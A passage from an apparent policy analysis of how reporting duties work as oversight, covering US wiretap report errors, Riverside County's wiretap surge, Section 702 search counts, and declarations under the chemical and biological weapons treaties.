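Filing has improved, but mostly from a low base. In 2025, federal prosecutors failed to supply usable data in time for 29% of the wiretaps that federal judges approved, compared with 9% for state prosecutors. State prosecutors are not necessarily more diligent, because the table omits any wiretap that neither the judge nor the prosecutor reports.

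Some of the lateness is deliberate. The Administrative Office accepts that prosecutors may hold back a report to avoid jeopardising an ongoing investigation, and it includes late reports in the following year's edition. Although this is reasonable for a single case, across thousands of cases it makes the yearly totals depend partly on when officials filed their reports.

The 24% fall in 2025 is an example. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) reported 1,157 wiretaps for 2024 and 416 for 2025. It explained that it had resolved "a historic backlog of wiretap cases" in 2024 and had since returned to its normal level. The DEA's drop of 741 is larger than the national fall of 562. If the two sets of figures count the same things, wiretaps by all other agencies rose by about 16%. An accurate news report that wiretapping fell by a quarter could therefore have misled readers about what most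 police forces were doing.

Late reports have misled readers before. *US Wiretap Data Getting Worse* (Sanchez, 2012) compares the totals reported in the news with the corrected totals that the Administrative Office published in later years. The first total for 2008 was 1,891, which appeared to be a 14% fall. Late reports eventually raised the total to 2,632 and reduced the fall to 10%. Even journalists who knew the subject well did not know how much the numbers grew after publication.

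Something similar may have happened in 2020, when the number of wiretaps approved by state judges fell by 40%. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts reported that people attributed the fall mainly to the pandemic. But California, which led the states in 2014, 2024 and 2025, was not among the six states with the most applications in 2020. The California Attorney General's separate report for 2020 has a table describing the year's interceptions that runs to more than thirty pages. California's police may have tapped far fewer phones, but it is at least as likely that many of the state's reports did not reach the federal office in time.

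A single wrong entry can badly distort an average. The average reported cost of a wiretap fell by 95% between 2023 and 2024, to $80,730. According to a footnote, the 2023 figures had included wiretaps in Suffolk, New York, with a total reported cost of $4.5 billion. That is about fifty times the total reported cost of all US wiretaps with cost data in 2024, so it was presumably a data-entry error. The footnote's figure is also inconsistent with the reported fall. Spread over all the roughly 2,100 wiretaps of 2023, $4.5 billion comes to more than $2 million each, but a 95% fall to $80,730 implies an earlier average of about $1.6 million.

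It is also hard to judge whether wiretaps are worthwhile, because trials take time. Wiretaps that ended in 2025 had led to 5,633 arrests but only 503 convictions by the end of that year. Prosecutors also reported 1,217 new convictions from wiretaps of earlier years, so the first count of convictions is a poor measure of the eventual results.

### The courts study their own report

In 2017 Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, wrote to the federal courts' policy-making body asking for more openness about electronic surveillance, including a better wiretap report. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research branch, then ran focus groups and surveys between 2019 and 2021. It heard separately from insiders such as judges and prosecutors, and from academics, lawyers, civil rights groups and congressional staff. The Markup's *Federal Study Acknowledges Failures in Police Surveillance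 Oversight* describes the resulting study as the courts' first public admission that their tracking was failing.

All the participants told the researchers that the report was consistently inaccurate. The people who complete the forms often had to guess what the forms required. Some did not know whether adding a phone to an investigation required a new wiretap order or only an extension of the existing one. One county might therefore report an investigation of five phones as one wiretap, while its neighbour would report the same investigation as five. State prosecutors said nobody had trained them to file. The forms also listed outdated technologies, which left people unsure how to describe what they had done.

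Nobody told them when they got it wrong. The study found that the Administrative Office gave no feedback on errors and omissions, and concluded that "without feedback, there is no accountability". Nor could the office penalise anyone who failed to report. Albert Gidari, a retired surveillance lawyer who took part, was surprised to learn that some states refused outright and that the office had no power to make them comply. Stephen Smith, a retired federal magistrate judge who also took part, had noticed that some big cities reported fewer wiretaps than small communities, and that Dallas reported none. ("I mean, come on.")

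The penalty for not reporting, P in the earlier model, is therefore close to zero. Most missing reports are probably the result of busy offices rather than misconduct, since the wiretaps are generally lawful and a judge knows about each one. But a prosecutor who did have something to hide would risk little by not reporting.

The forms have changed somewhat since the study. The Administrative Office's recent reports refer to new form numbers and data quality checks, and the share of wiretaps without prosecutors' data has fallen. When a form fails the checks, however, the office does not enter the wiretap in its database, so a careless form that would once have put a wrong number into the total may now remove the wiretap from it. The 2025 report does not give the number of failed forms, which would be easy to add and would help readers judge how far to trust the other figures.

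Participants also wanted Congress to give the office power to enforce the duty, and Wyden planned a bill to require similar reports on other kinds of surveillance. Neither proposal seems to have become law. The last amendment on the office's list of changes to the reporting rules moved the deadlines in 2010.

Telephone companies have counted far more wiretap orders than appear in the official counts, which suggests that missing reports from prosecutors are only part of the problem.

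### Few refusals and many uncounted methods

Judges must also report refusals, but these are rare. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts recorded one refusal by a state judge in 2014, when American judges approved 3,554 wiretaps.

That number does not show whether judges are careful. A critic will take it to mean that judges approve applications without scrutiny. A prosecutor could answer that applications take a lot of work to prepare and are reviewed by several people before they reach a judge, so the weak ones have already been dropped. Judges can also express doubts without formally refusing. If a judge says that the evidence looks thin and the prosecutor withdraws the application to improve it, the judge has neither issued nor denied an order, so the law does not require a report. Counting the applications that prosecutors withdrew or rewrote at a judge's request would help to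 show how careful judges are.

The law also covers only some methods of surveillance. The police do not have to report an interception if one party to the conversation agreed to it, or the use of a pen register, which records the numbers a phone dials but not what anyone says. Foreign-intelligence surveillance has its own reports, most of them confidential. The wiretap report also leaves out newer tools, such as "geofence" warrants, which make a company identify the phones that were in a given area at a given time, and "stingrays", devices that intercept data from nearby phones. Police demands for messages that a company has stored are left out too, because they involve no interception.

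The official figures fell from 4,148 wiretaps in 2015 to 1,735 in 2025. Police may have become more restrained, but they may also have turned to methods that are cheaper than a $93,000 wiretap, work better against encryption and never appear in the report. A duty that covers one method gives little information about surveillance as a whole if officers can easily choose another, as with European police who search recorded footage to avoid the rules on live face recognition.

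### Riverside County

The best evidence that publication can restrain anyone comes from Riverside County, east of Los Angeles. The county approved 305 wiretaps in 2012 and 329 in 2013, according to KESQ's *Riverside County District Attorney looks to reduce the number of wiretaps performed*, a local television report. The number then nearly doubled. A single judge signed 602 orders in 2014, while every other judge in California together authorised 345, as an appeal court noted in an opinion excerpted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. That one judge accounted for about 17% of all the wiretaps in the United States. (Other sources put the county's total for the year at 624.)

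Federal drug agents accounted for much of the growth. In *DEA eavesdropping tripled, bypassed federal courts*, Heath (2015) reported for USA TODAY that the DEA was taking 60% of its eavesdropping requests to local prosecutors and judges. Current and former officials said local approval was often faster and easier to get than federal approval. Federal lawyers mostly declined to use the Riverside wiretaps in federal court because they doubted the orders were legal.

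By 2017 the county's total had fallen to 118, down 82% from 640 in 2015. The order of events does not clearly show that reporters' exposure of the county caused the fall.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2015 | Mike Hestrin takes office as district attorney, the county's chief prosecutor |
| January and February 2015 | The office approves 126 wiretaps |
| By 22 May 2015 | California's own figures for 2014 are public |
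| 2 June 2015 | USA TODAY publishes Heath's story on the DEA |
| 1 July 2015 | The federal report for 2014 appears |
| Summer 2015 | Hestrin introduces a stricter standard, by his own account |
| November 2015 | Reporters reveal that hundreds of the county's wiretaps were probably illegal |
| Early 2016 | Hestrin has approved 14 wiretaps so far that year |
| 30 June 2016 | The federal report for 2015 appears |

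The November stories, by USA TODAY and the local newspaper, The Desert Sun, were the most damaging. They disclosed that Hestrin's predecessor, Paul Zellerbach, had left subordinates to approve applications that the law required the district attorney to review personally. This put more than 700 wiretaps at risk of challenge. But according to the USA TODAY story excerpted in Slashdot's *Prosecutors Halt Vast, Likely Illegal DEA Wiretap Operation*, Hestrin dated the reforms to "last summer". If that is right, the November stories cannot have caused them.

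Earlier publicity could have done so. The state's figures for 2014 were online by 22 May. That date appears in the file address of the copy of *California Electronic Interceptions Report 2014* (2015) kept by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. Techdirt's *Documents Show DEA Running Ever-Increasing Number Of Wiretap Applications Through Friendlier Local*, which covered Heath's June story, already noted that Riverside's judges approved more wiretaps than those of any other jurisdiction in the country.

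The dates are uncertain. KESQ places the new policy late in 2015 and calls it a response to critics, so the November stories could have prompted it after all. Hestrin may have tightened the rules twice, first requiring a strong link to the county and later reviewing every request in person. The Desert Sun, as quoted in Techdirt's *With Arrival Of New DA, The DEA's 'Likely Illegal' Wiretap Warrants More*, found that the office had approved most of the year's wiretaps in the first half of 2015, before the stricter standard. This favours a summer date, though monthly counts would be better evidence than anyone's recollection.

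The change of prosecutor does not explain the fall by itself. In Hestrin's first two months, the office approved 63 wiretaps a month, more than the 2014 average of about 52. The office's practice changed later, and the new district attorney's view may have too. Hestrin told KESQ that being the highest in the country "did raise red flags for me". A district attorney can count the office's own wiretaps, but needs figures from other offices, such as those in a national report, to learn that the count is the highest in the country.

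The stricter policy may instead have been a response to the law. According to Techdirt's *California Police Used Illegal Wiretap Warrants In Hundreds Of Drug Prosecutions* (2015), Hestrin brought the office's policy into line with a ruling by the federal appeals court for the western states. A prosecutor who knew that courts might throw out the evidence had good reason to be stricter, even without questions from a newspaper. A new district attorney could also reform the system with little damage to his own reputation, since the embarrassment fell mostly on Zellerbach.

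Publication therefore made the county stand out, and probably caused part of the fall. The official figures gave reporters a place to look, but it took months of further reporting to discover that the district attorney had not reviewed the applications. Publishing the figures had also not prevented the number of wiretaps from doubling. The federal report covering Riverside's worst year came out only in June 2016, when the wiretaps had already dwindled. Congress, the report's official recipient, played little part.

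It is also unclear how much surveillance stopped, because the DEA could take its requests to other counties or states. Los Angeles County does not seem to have absorbed many of them, since it approved 230 wiretaps in 2017 and, by KESQ's figures, about 200 in 2014. Nobody has traced whether the rest went elsewhere. Hestrin's office also kept refusing to release its old and new wiretap policies, as EFF complained in 2018, so outsiders who saw the number of wiretaps fall could not read the rule that was supposed to keep it down.

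### Telling the people who were tapped

A separate duty covers notice to the people whose phones the police tapped, which yearly totals do not provide. In California, the judge must order the agency to notify the people named in a wiretap order, and other known parties to the conversations, no later than 90 days after the order ends. Under the text published by FindLaw, the notice must state that there was an order, when it applied and whether the police intercepted anything. A judge can postpone the notice for good cause. Federal law has a similar rule.

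This notice fits what McCubbins and Schwartz called a fire alarm. It goes to the person with the strongest motive to complain, late enough not to spoil the investigation. A regulator with a thousand reports to read may miss one odd wiretap, but the person whose calls it recorded will want to know why.

In June and July 2015, police tapped the phone of Miguel Guerrero, a retired California Highway Patrol officer with no criminal record, under one of Riverside's 640 orders. Prosecutors said they had notified the people affected, but Guerrero never received a notice. He learned of the wiretap in 2016 from friends and relatives who had received theirs. He was never charged with a crime in connection with it. A second target of the county's wiretaps gave a similar account, according to EFF, which represented them both.

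The failure was discovered only because the law requires notice to several people for the same wiretap. If the target had been the sole recipient, a lost or unsent letter would have left no trace outside the prosecutor's office. Requiring notice to more than one person is a simple way to check whether notices are being sent.

Even people who receive a notice are not told what suspicion led to the wiretap, so they cannot tell whether to complain. Guerrero went to court in 2018 to see the wiretap application. The trial judge refused and called the county's volume of wiretaps "nothing more than routine". The appeal court overturned that decision in 2020. According to EFF, the appeal court held that a target may inspect the papers if a judge finds that this is in the interests of justice, without having to overcome a presumption of secrecy. It also told the trial court to take the huge number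 of Riverside wiretaps into account.

The yearly figures thus became useful outside Congress. A total cannot show that a particular wiretap was illegal, but it can help a person who suspects this to get the file opened. Guerrero's request depended on both duties. Without a notice (in this case somebody else's), Guerrero would not have known to ask, and without the published totals, the request would have been harder to distinguish from any other.

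Jennifer Lynch, an EFF lawyer, argued for going further and unsealing wiretap orders automatically after a set time, unless the police could justify keeping a particular order secret. Hestrin replied that "secrecy is necessary" for wiretaps to work. As with face-recognition searches, this reason weakens once any trial is over, and it is even weaker for someone like Guerrero, who already knew about the wiretap and faced no charges three years later.

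European police could not easily copy this kind of notice for live face recognition. A wiretap is tied to a phone number, and usually a name, so the police know where to send the letter. When cameras compare 40,000 faces at a railway station, the police do not know who most of the passengers are and would have to identify them all to notify them. They could notify the few people whom the system flagged and officers stopped, such as the father and daughter in the earlier example, and inform the rest through a public notice at the station once the search was over.

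## Confidential reports: intelligence surveillance

Guerrero learned of the wiretap on his phone because other people had received letters about it. People whose messages the US government collects for intelligence purposes rarely have even that chance to find out. In 2025, the government gave notice in only six criminal proceedings that it meant to use certain information from foreign-intelligence surveillance, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) by ODNI, the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies. The government had about 350,000 targets that year under a single provision, Section 702.

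Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies without a court order for each person. The government may not target Americans, but it collects the messages they exchange with its targets. The FBI receives a small part of the collection, covering about 3% of targets in 2025, and may search it for an American's name, phone number or email address. (Official counts also treat permanent residents and some companies and associations as Americans.) These searches are the permitted exception, because the government would normally need an individual court order to collect an American's messages directly.

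### Who hears about a search

Suppose an FBI analyst suspects that foreign hackers have approached an engineer in Denver, and wants to search the collection for the engineer's email address. The analyst must first write down the facts that make the search likely to find foreign intelligence and get an FBI lawyer's approval, but nobody tells the engineer about the search.

Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division obtain the FBI's search logs every week. If they find that a search broke the rules, they must report the violation to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, eleven federal judges who work mostly in secret. The violation also goes into half-yearly reports to the intelligence and judiciary committees of Congress. The public receives only a total, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence must publish each April. Under the statute in PolicyRisk's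 *§1873 Annual reports*, the FBI also sends the committees quarterly counts and a yearly report on staff it has disciplined.

The court has more power than most recipients of notices because the government needs its approval every year. The judges consider past violations when they review the rules for collecting and searching the data, and they can limit or end the programme. In February 2025 the court refused an application to use Section 702 against drug trafficking because the rules did not protect Americans' data well enough. It approved the application in April, after the government had amended the rules.

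The court also decides applications to monitor particular people, and the share it approves unchanged depends on whether the count uses the government's first proposals or its final applications. In a yearly letter to Congress, the Department of Justice (2026) reports that the court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance in 2025 and modified eight of the orders. The courts' administrative office counts applications as the government first proposed them and includes those for physical searches. Judges modified or refused 100 of those 257 applications (39%), modifying 82, refusing 15 in part and refusing three completely. The report on criminal wiretaps has no comparable figure.

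### What the court learned

Early audits of the FBI's searches found no significant problems. But from about 2016, the National Security Division found a growing number of violations, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025). Many staff misunderstood the legal standard. They could also use a "batch job" to search for a long list of names with a single justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of improper searches.

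In October 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's practices violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. It favoured a proposal from outside experts it had appointed to make staff write down a reason for each search for an American. The FBI introduced written reasons in 2019 but let staff choose one from a menu. The court later questioned whether a menu choice was a statement of facts, and in autumn 2021 the FBI began requiring staff to write their own reasons.

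Meanwhile the violations continued. FBI staff improperly searched for members of Congress, people arrested during the summer 2020 protests, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In September 2021 the court called the problems "substantial and persistent". EPIC's *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes* (2022) describes an inspector general's earlier finding that poor communication between the FBI's lawyers and the National Security Division had substantially delayed the reports to the court.

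### The yearly counts

The table gives the official figures, with the main changes in each period.

| December to November | Searches for Americans | Changes during the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | 852,894 | The FBI creates an internal audit office |
| 2020–21 | 2,964,643 | Searches exclude Section 702 data unless staff opt in; lawyers must approve batches of 100 or more; staff must write their own reasons |
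| 2021–22 | 119,383 | Senior officials must approve searches for politicians and journalists |
| 2022–23 | 57,094 | Penalties for negligent searches; lawyers must approve every batch; staff must write the reason before searching |
| 2023–24 | 5,518 | A new law requires approval and an outside audit of every search for an American |
| 2024–25 | 7,413 | The FBI switches off an uncounted search tool, then restores it with logging |

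These figures differ from those first published. According to Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, the FBI originally reported up to 3.4 million searches for 2021 and about 200,000 for 2022. Starting with the figure for 2022, the FBI has counted each search term once a year, however often staff use it. The lower figures for 2020 and 2021 in the table appear to use this method too. The change does not explain the fall from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023, because the 2022 figure already excludes repeats, though Just Security's account could give the impression that the change contributed.

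The total counts search terms rather than people, so an American with ten email addresses and phone numbers can add ten to it. A batch of 50 terms adds 50 even if only one of them belongs to an American. Batches in a single investigation of foreign hackers caused most of the increase in 2021, so the fall from that year looks steeper than the change in everyday practice. The fall from 2020 to 2022 is still 86%.

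### Separating the causes of the fall

A change in the FBI's search systems was probably the main cause of the first large fall. Until mid-2021, the systems included Section 702 data by default, so staff who forgot to exclude it searched Americans' messages unintentionally. The court called the new opt-in setting the "only apparent explanation" for a steep decline over the next three months. The setting works even if nobody reads a report, but Justice Department leaders ordered it after the court complained about violations it had learned of from the National Security Division's reports. Confidential reporting therefore contributed indirectly, about five years after the violations began to rise.

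Publishing the totals cannot have caused that fall, because the FBI did not release any until 2022.

The second large fall, from 57,094 to 5,518, is harder to explain. Most of it must have come before the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024, which made approval compulsory for nearly every search for an American. The reporting year had begun in December, and at the previous year's rate the FBI would have made about 22,000 searches before the Act took effect, four times the total for the whole year.

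The changes of 2023 fit the timing better. Staff ran 33 batches in the spring of that year, 11 in the summer, one in the autumn and none in the winter. The FBI introduced penalties for negligent searches in June, and from September lawyers had to approve even the smallest batch. Congress was also deciding whether to renew Section 702, which was due to expire at the end of 2023 and, after an extension, in April 2024. A proposal to require a warrant or similar court order failed in the House by a single vote. The FBI adopted the penalties after members of Congress had asked what happened to staff who broke the rules, so the threat of losing the power probably had some effect. But searches rose by 34% in the year before the next deadline.

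The FBI seldom imposed the penalties. In more than 800 cases decided by November 2024, it found six employees negligent, suspended their access and retrained them. It referred one other for possible intentional or reckless misconduct. Yet some staff spoke of "FISA jail", after the initials of the surveillance act. As in New York, the penalties people expected may have mattered more than those their superiors imposed. One of the six negligent employees had labelled an American as a foreigner to see search results without writing a reason, although the search met the legal standard.

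As the number of searches fell, so did the share of audited searches that failed the legal standard, from 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022 and below 1% in the year after the 2024 law. In that last year the auditors examined 9,089 searches for Americans, including repeats, and found that 127 broke a rule. Only 68 of these failed the legal standard, 37 because of typing errors. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General relied on the auditors' judgments rather than checking individual searches itself. It credits approval by lawyers, written reasons and audits with part of the improvement, but could not measure their separate effects. PCLOB, the government's privacy oversight board, also credits the approval rules with helping to reduce violations.

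Some FBI and Justice Department officials worry that staff now avoid searches they ought to make. Colleagues have told these officials that searches were not worth the paperwork and later questions, especially since many find nothing. None of the staff interviewed who run searches admitted to holding back, and neither the FBI nor its overseers have analysed the reasons for the decline in searches. Outsiders cannot check for threats that the FBI missed, whereas researchers could check New York's homicide figures.

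### The searches that nobody counted

An FBI analyst who had found a foreign target's messages could use a filter to select someone in contact with that target and read that person's messages. If the person was American, this was a search for an American, but the FBI did not treat it as one, so its system did not require approval or a reason and did not record the use. The National Security Division learned of the filter around August 2024. Its lawyers have no access to the system, but have found other such problems by watching FBI staff use it.

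They promptly told the court, then spent months deciding whether using the filter counted as a search. The FBI didn't switch the filter off until early 2025. Until then, the court knew of a probable violation while it continued. Without records, nobody can say how often staff used the filter or whether they had good reasons.

The National Security Division argued that most uses of the filter would probably have met the legal standard, because it only narrowed the results of searches that already had to meet that standard. Just Security objects that the true number of searches for 2024 and 2025 is unknown. These claims are compatible, because a lawful search can still be missing from the total. ODNI's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* nevertheless presents a 94% drop between 2022 and 2025. Uses of the filter may also have gone uncounted in earlier years, in which case the trend could be more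 accurate than the totals. There is no evidence that staff used the filter to avoid the new rules, although the rules gave them a reason to.

The Brennan Center, a legal institute that favours a warrant requirement, cites press reports of a classified court ruling in March 2026. According to those reports, the FBI had been using a second filter outside the rules, and the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA had similar tools. If so, ODNI's counts for those agencies are incomplete too. As with Ireland's "biometric analysis", the duty to report depends on what officials decide to call a search.

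### Telling eight lawmakers

The intelligence committees normally receive reports through members and staff with security clearance. For the most sensitive covert operations, the president may limit notice to eight lawmakers: the party leaders in each chamber and the two senior members of each intelligence committee.

The White House used similarly restricted briefings for a surveillance programme that President George W. Bush authorised after the attacks of September 2001. The programme let the NSA intercept some communications of people in the United States without the court orders that the surveillance act normally required. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a briefing on 17 July 2003. He sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter the same day and kept a copy. Rockefeller wrote that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer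 and could not consult his staff, and so felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the activities. The programme continued, and *The New York Times* revealed it to the public in December 2005.

The executive argues for limited briefings because each additional person briefed makes a leak more likely. A target who learns how the government listens can change phones, and a foreign service that expects leaks may stop sharing information. If presidents had to tell whole committees about everything, they might also delay telling them or say less. This argument is persuasive for an operation that will end in days and could get people killed if it leaks. It is weaker for a programme that runs for years, when a few cleared lawyers and engineers could help lawmakers understand it.

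Several of the lawmakers briefed supported the programme, so secrecy was not the only reason Congress did not stop it. But a lawmaker who objected could do little alone, because cutting off the money or changing the law would have required votes from colleagues who were not allowed to know why. The surveillance court also works in secret, but it can consult outside experts and refuse approval. The 2024 law lets certain members of Congress and their staff attend the court's proceedings. It also generally requires the FBI, when it searches for a member by name, to notify that member and congressional leaders. The FBI told the inspector general that it gave no such notices in the law's first year.

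### The rules in late 2026

The 2024 law renewed Section 702 for only two years. In April 2026 Congress agreed on a short extension while some members held out for a warrant requirement (Guariglia, *Keep Pushing*, 2026). By 12 June attempts at another temporary extension had failed and the law was about to expire (ABC News, *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, 2026). The surveillance could continue anyway because the court had renewed its yearly approval on 17 March, which The American Prospect reports keeps the programme running until March 2027 whatever Congress does. Unless Congress has since renewed the law, the programme in late 2026 depends on that approval. Threatening to let the law lapse is less effective if collection can continue for months afterwards.

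Only some of the reporting duties depend on the expired provisions. A separate part of the surveillance act, which has no expiry date, requires the yearly public totals and the FBI's quarterly counts. The court's own rules require violations to be reported to it. The part of the act that was due to expire requires the half-yearly reports to the committees, though these presumably continue while the collection does.

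The duty to audit every search for an American was due to end by 20 April 2026. The inspector general had urged the National Security Division to continue those audits, partly because the FBI's own audit office was too small to take over. The office's national security unit had three employees and three contractors, and in 2025 the FBI abolished the post of the assistant director who led it. The next public totals are due in April 2027, a month after the court's approval expires.

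## Treaty declarations of permitted work with banned weapons materials

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets its 193 member states keep small amounts of substances that it bans as weapons. A defence laboratory that tests gas masks against sarin, for example, needs some sarin and chemists who can make it. The permitted work uses the same materials and skills as the forbidden work, so this exception is a close precedent for exceptions to a ban on any dangerous capability. The convention relies on the fact that nerve agent is a physical material that inspectors can weigh. An FBI search is harder to check, because an auditor has nothing to find if the computer fails to log it.

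Two other treaties have different rules for permitted work. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, states are asked to submit yearly reports, which nobody verifies. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, required countries to apply each year to keep using a banned pesticide.

### Who may make nerve agents

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the chemical weapons treaty. The treaty's strictest rules cover the chemicals on a list called Schedule 1. OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) explains that these chemicals have little or no peaceful purpose and that states developed or used them mainly as weapons.

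The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* limits a state's use of Schedule 1 chemicals to research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and to amounts that those purposes justify. The state may never hold more than one tonne of them in total or acquire more than one tonne in a year. Production must take place at a facility the state has approved, except for work in small laboratories.

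| Place of production | Purposes | Most it may make in a year | Declared and inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "single small-scale facility" per country | All four | Within the national limit of one tonne | Yes |
| One further facility | Protective | 10 kg | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg each | Yes |
| Laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g each | No |

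The treaty also limits each reaction vessel at the main facility to 100 litres and prohibits setting up the production line to run continuously. A government that wanted to make weapons there would have to rebuild the plant first, and it must notify the OPCW of planned changes 180 days ahead.

The exemption for laboratories spares universities and drug companies a lot of paperwork. But the 100-gram threshold is equal to thousands of lethal doses of a nerve agent, so it protects against military stockpiling much better than against poisonings.

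When one state sends a Schedule 1 chemical to another, both must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before the transfer. The annex gives the OPCW no power to refuse the transfer, whereas the American agency that reviews chip exports can refuse them. The two notices let the OPCW compare independent accounts of the same shipment. States later relaxed this rule for saxitoxin, a shellfish poison. When sending up to 5 milligrams for medical or diagnostic use, they need only give notice by the time of transfer.

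The treaty bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not, but the declaration duty depends on a list that changes slowly. The nerve agent that poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury in 2018 belonged to a group that was not yet on Schedule 1. According to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022), states amended the lists for the first time in 2019, adding three families of chemicals and one individual chemical.

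### Balancing the books

Each approved facility produces two declarations a year. The first, due at least 90 days before the year begins, covers what the facility plans to make and why. The second, due within 90 days after the year ends, covers the facility's activities that year. For the main facility, this includes how much of each chemical it made, received, used, shipped and still had in storage, and which listed ingredients were used to make each chemical.

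The declared amounts have to add up. Suppose a defence laboratory starts the year with 300 grams of a nerve agent, makes 500, uses 600 to test masks and ships 50 to an ally. It should have 150 grams left. If inspectors find only 90, 60 grams are missing and the laboratory has to explain why.

The amount used is the easiest figure to falsify, because the chemical no longer exists. If the laboratory used 540 grams but declared 600, it could hide 60 grams and its declared figures would still add up. Inspectors would have to compare the declaration with the test records, and perhaps ask how many masks the laboratory tested. The treaty gives them a basis for this at smaller approved facilities, where they check that the amounts are consistent with the declared purpose. All approved facilities are subject to inspections and on-site monitoring instruments.

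By the end of August 2025, the OPCW had made 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, or about 170 a year. The total includes ordinary chemical plants that handle less dangerous substances, and the OPCW does not give a separate figure for Schedule 1 facilities. It had also made 3,518 inspections related to chemical weapons, mostly to watch states destroy them.

States mostly file their declarations, though often late. According to OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), 24 states declared plans for Schedule 1 facilities in 2026. Belgium, Finland and Serbia missed the deadline by between 11 and 34 days. Late filing is more common in the wider set of yearly declarations, which includes the ordinary chemical industry. Of the 90 states that had declared their 2024 activities by March 2026, 21 had filed late, and Kuwait was almost a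 year late. Another 11 declared that they had nothing to report. American prosecutors with no wiretaps to report do not have to file such a declaration.

### What Syria left out

Syria joined the treaty in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people. It had to declare and give up its whole chemical weapons programme. That declaration differs from a yearly report on permitted work, but both are hard to check because inspectors start from the state's own list.

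Syria declared more than 1,300 tons of chemical agents, and by January 2016 the OPCW had verified the destruction of everything declared. But its inspectors also found that the declaration was incomplete. Over 27 rounds of talks, they took samples, interviewed experts and studied documents, and Syria amended its declaration 20 times. Of the 26 problems the inspectors raised, 19 were still unresolved when President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. OPCW investigators also found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once around the town of Lataminah in March 2017, more than three years after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

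The new government let inspectors look beyond the 26 locations Syria had declared. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that over 100 other locations may have been involved in chemical weapons work. In May 2026 a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of them. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August. Other material may be lost, including 75 undeclared cylinders that disappeared from a site near Aleppo before inspectors visited in January 2026. Syria's army is investigating the disappearance.

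In July 2025, the OPCW's director-general said there was "no doubt" that Assad's government had tried to mislead inspectors (OPCW, 2025). Russia, Assad's former ally, told the UN Security Council that the OPCW was assigning blame too quickly and had "long ago compromised itself". Russia's objection is about who hid the weapons, and it does little to show that Syria's declaration was accurate.

The treaty covers undeclared sites through challenge inspections, which any member can demand at short notice anywhere in another member state. Only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's executive council can stop one. No state has ever demanded a challenge inspection, in Syria or anywhere else. A demand is a public accusation, and if the inspectors found nothing, the government that made it would look foolish or malicious. In the earlier model's terms, inspectors made false entries about declared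 sites risky, but the chance of discovery at undeclared sites stayed low enough for Syria to accept.

### Biological reports that nobody checks

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and has 189 parties, has no equivalent of the OPCW. A support unit with four posts organises its meetings and collects reports. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the suspect or its ally may have a veto.

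In 1986 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) agreed to exchange information every year as a confidence-building measure. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), the forms now cover research laboratories and biodefence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, publication of research, national laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. The convention doesn't limit how much of an organism a state may keep for peaceful purposes, and no inspectors visit to check the declarations.

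Participation has grown slowly. Fewer than 20 states reported in the first year, about 40 a year in the late 1990s and about 70 around 2010. The record is 113, apparently from 2024. By 12 September 2025, five months after that year's deadline, 108 parties (57%) had reported. The public cannot read all of the reports because the UN disarmament office publishes them only with the state's consent (UNODA, *CBM statistics*, 2024). Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures*, call the exchange a promising tool but list low participation, restricted access to many reports, doubts about accuracy and a lack of analysis among its weaknesses.

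A government can file unchecked reports while hiding banned work, as the Soviet Union did. It was one of the treaty's three depositary governments and went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people and operated partly behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which the government blamed on contaminated meat. The Soviet Union took part in the yearly exchanges when they began in 1987, but continued its weapons work.

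Defectors did far more than the declaration forms to expose the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. After others had forced the truth out, Russia admitted to offensive work in its report that year, on a form about past programmes that the parties had only just added.

Supporters of the reports can argue that they are useful even if adversaries are dishonest. CBW Events (2025), which publishes daily accounts of the treaty's meetings, notes that preparing a report can help a government carry out the treaty at home. A ministry that has to list its high-security laboratories may discover some it did not know about. Baker and colleagues suspected a similar effect among the water suppliers.

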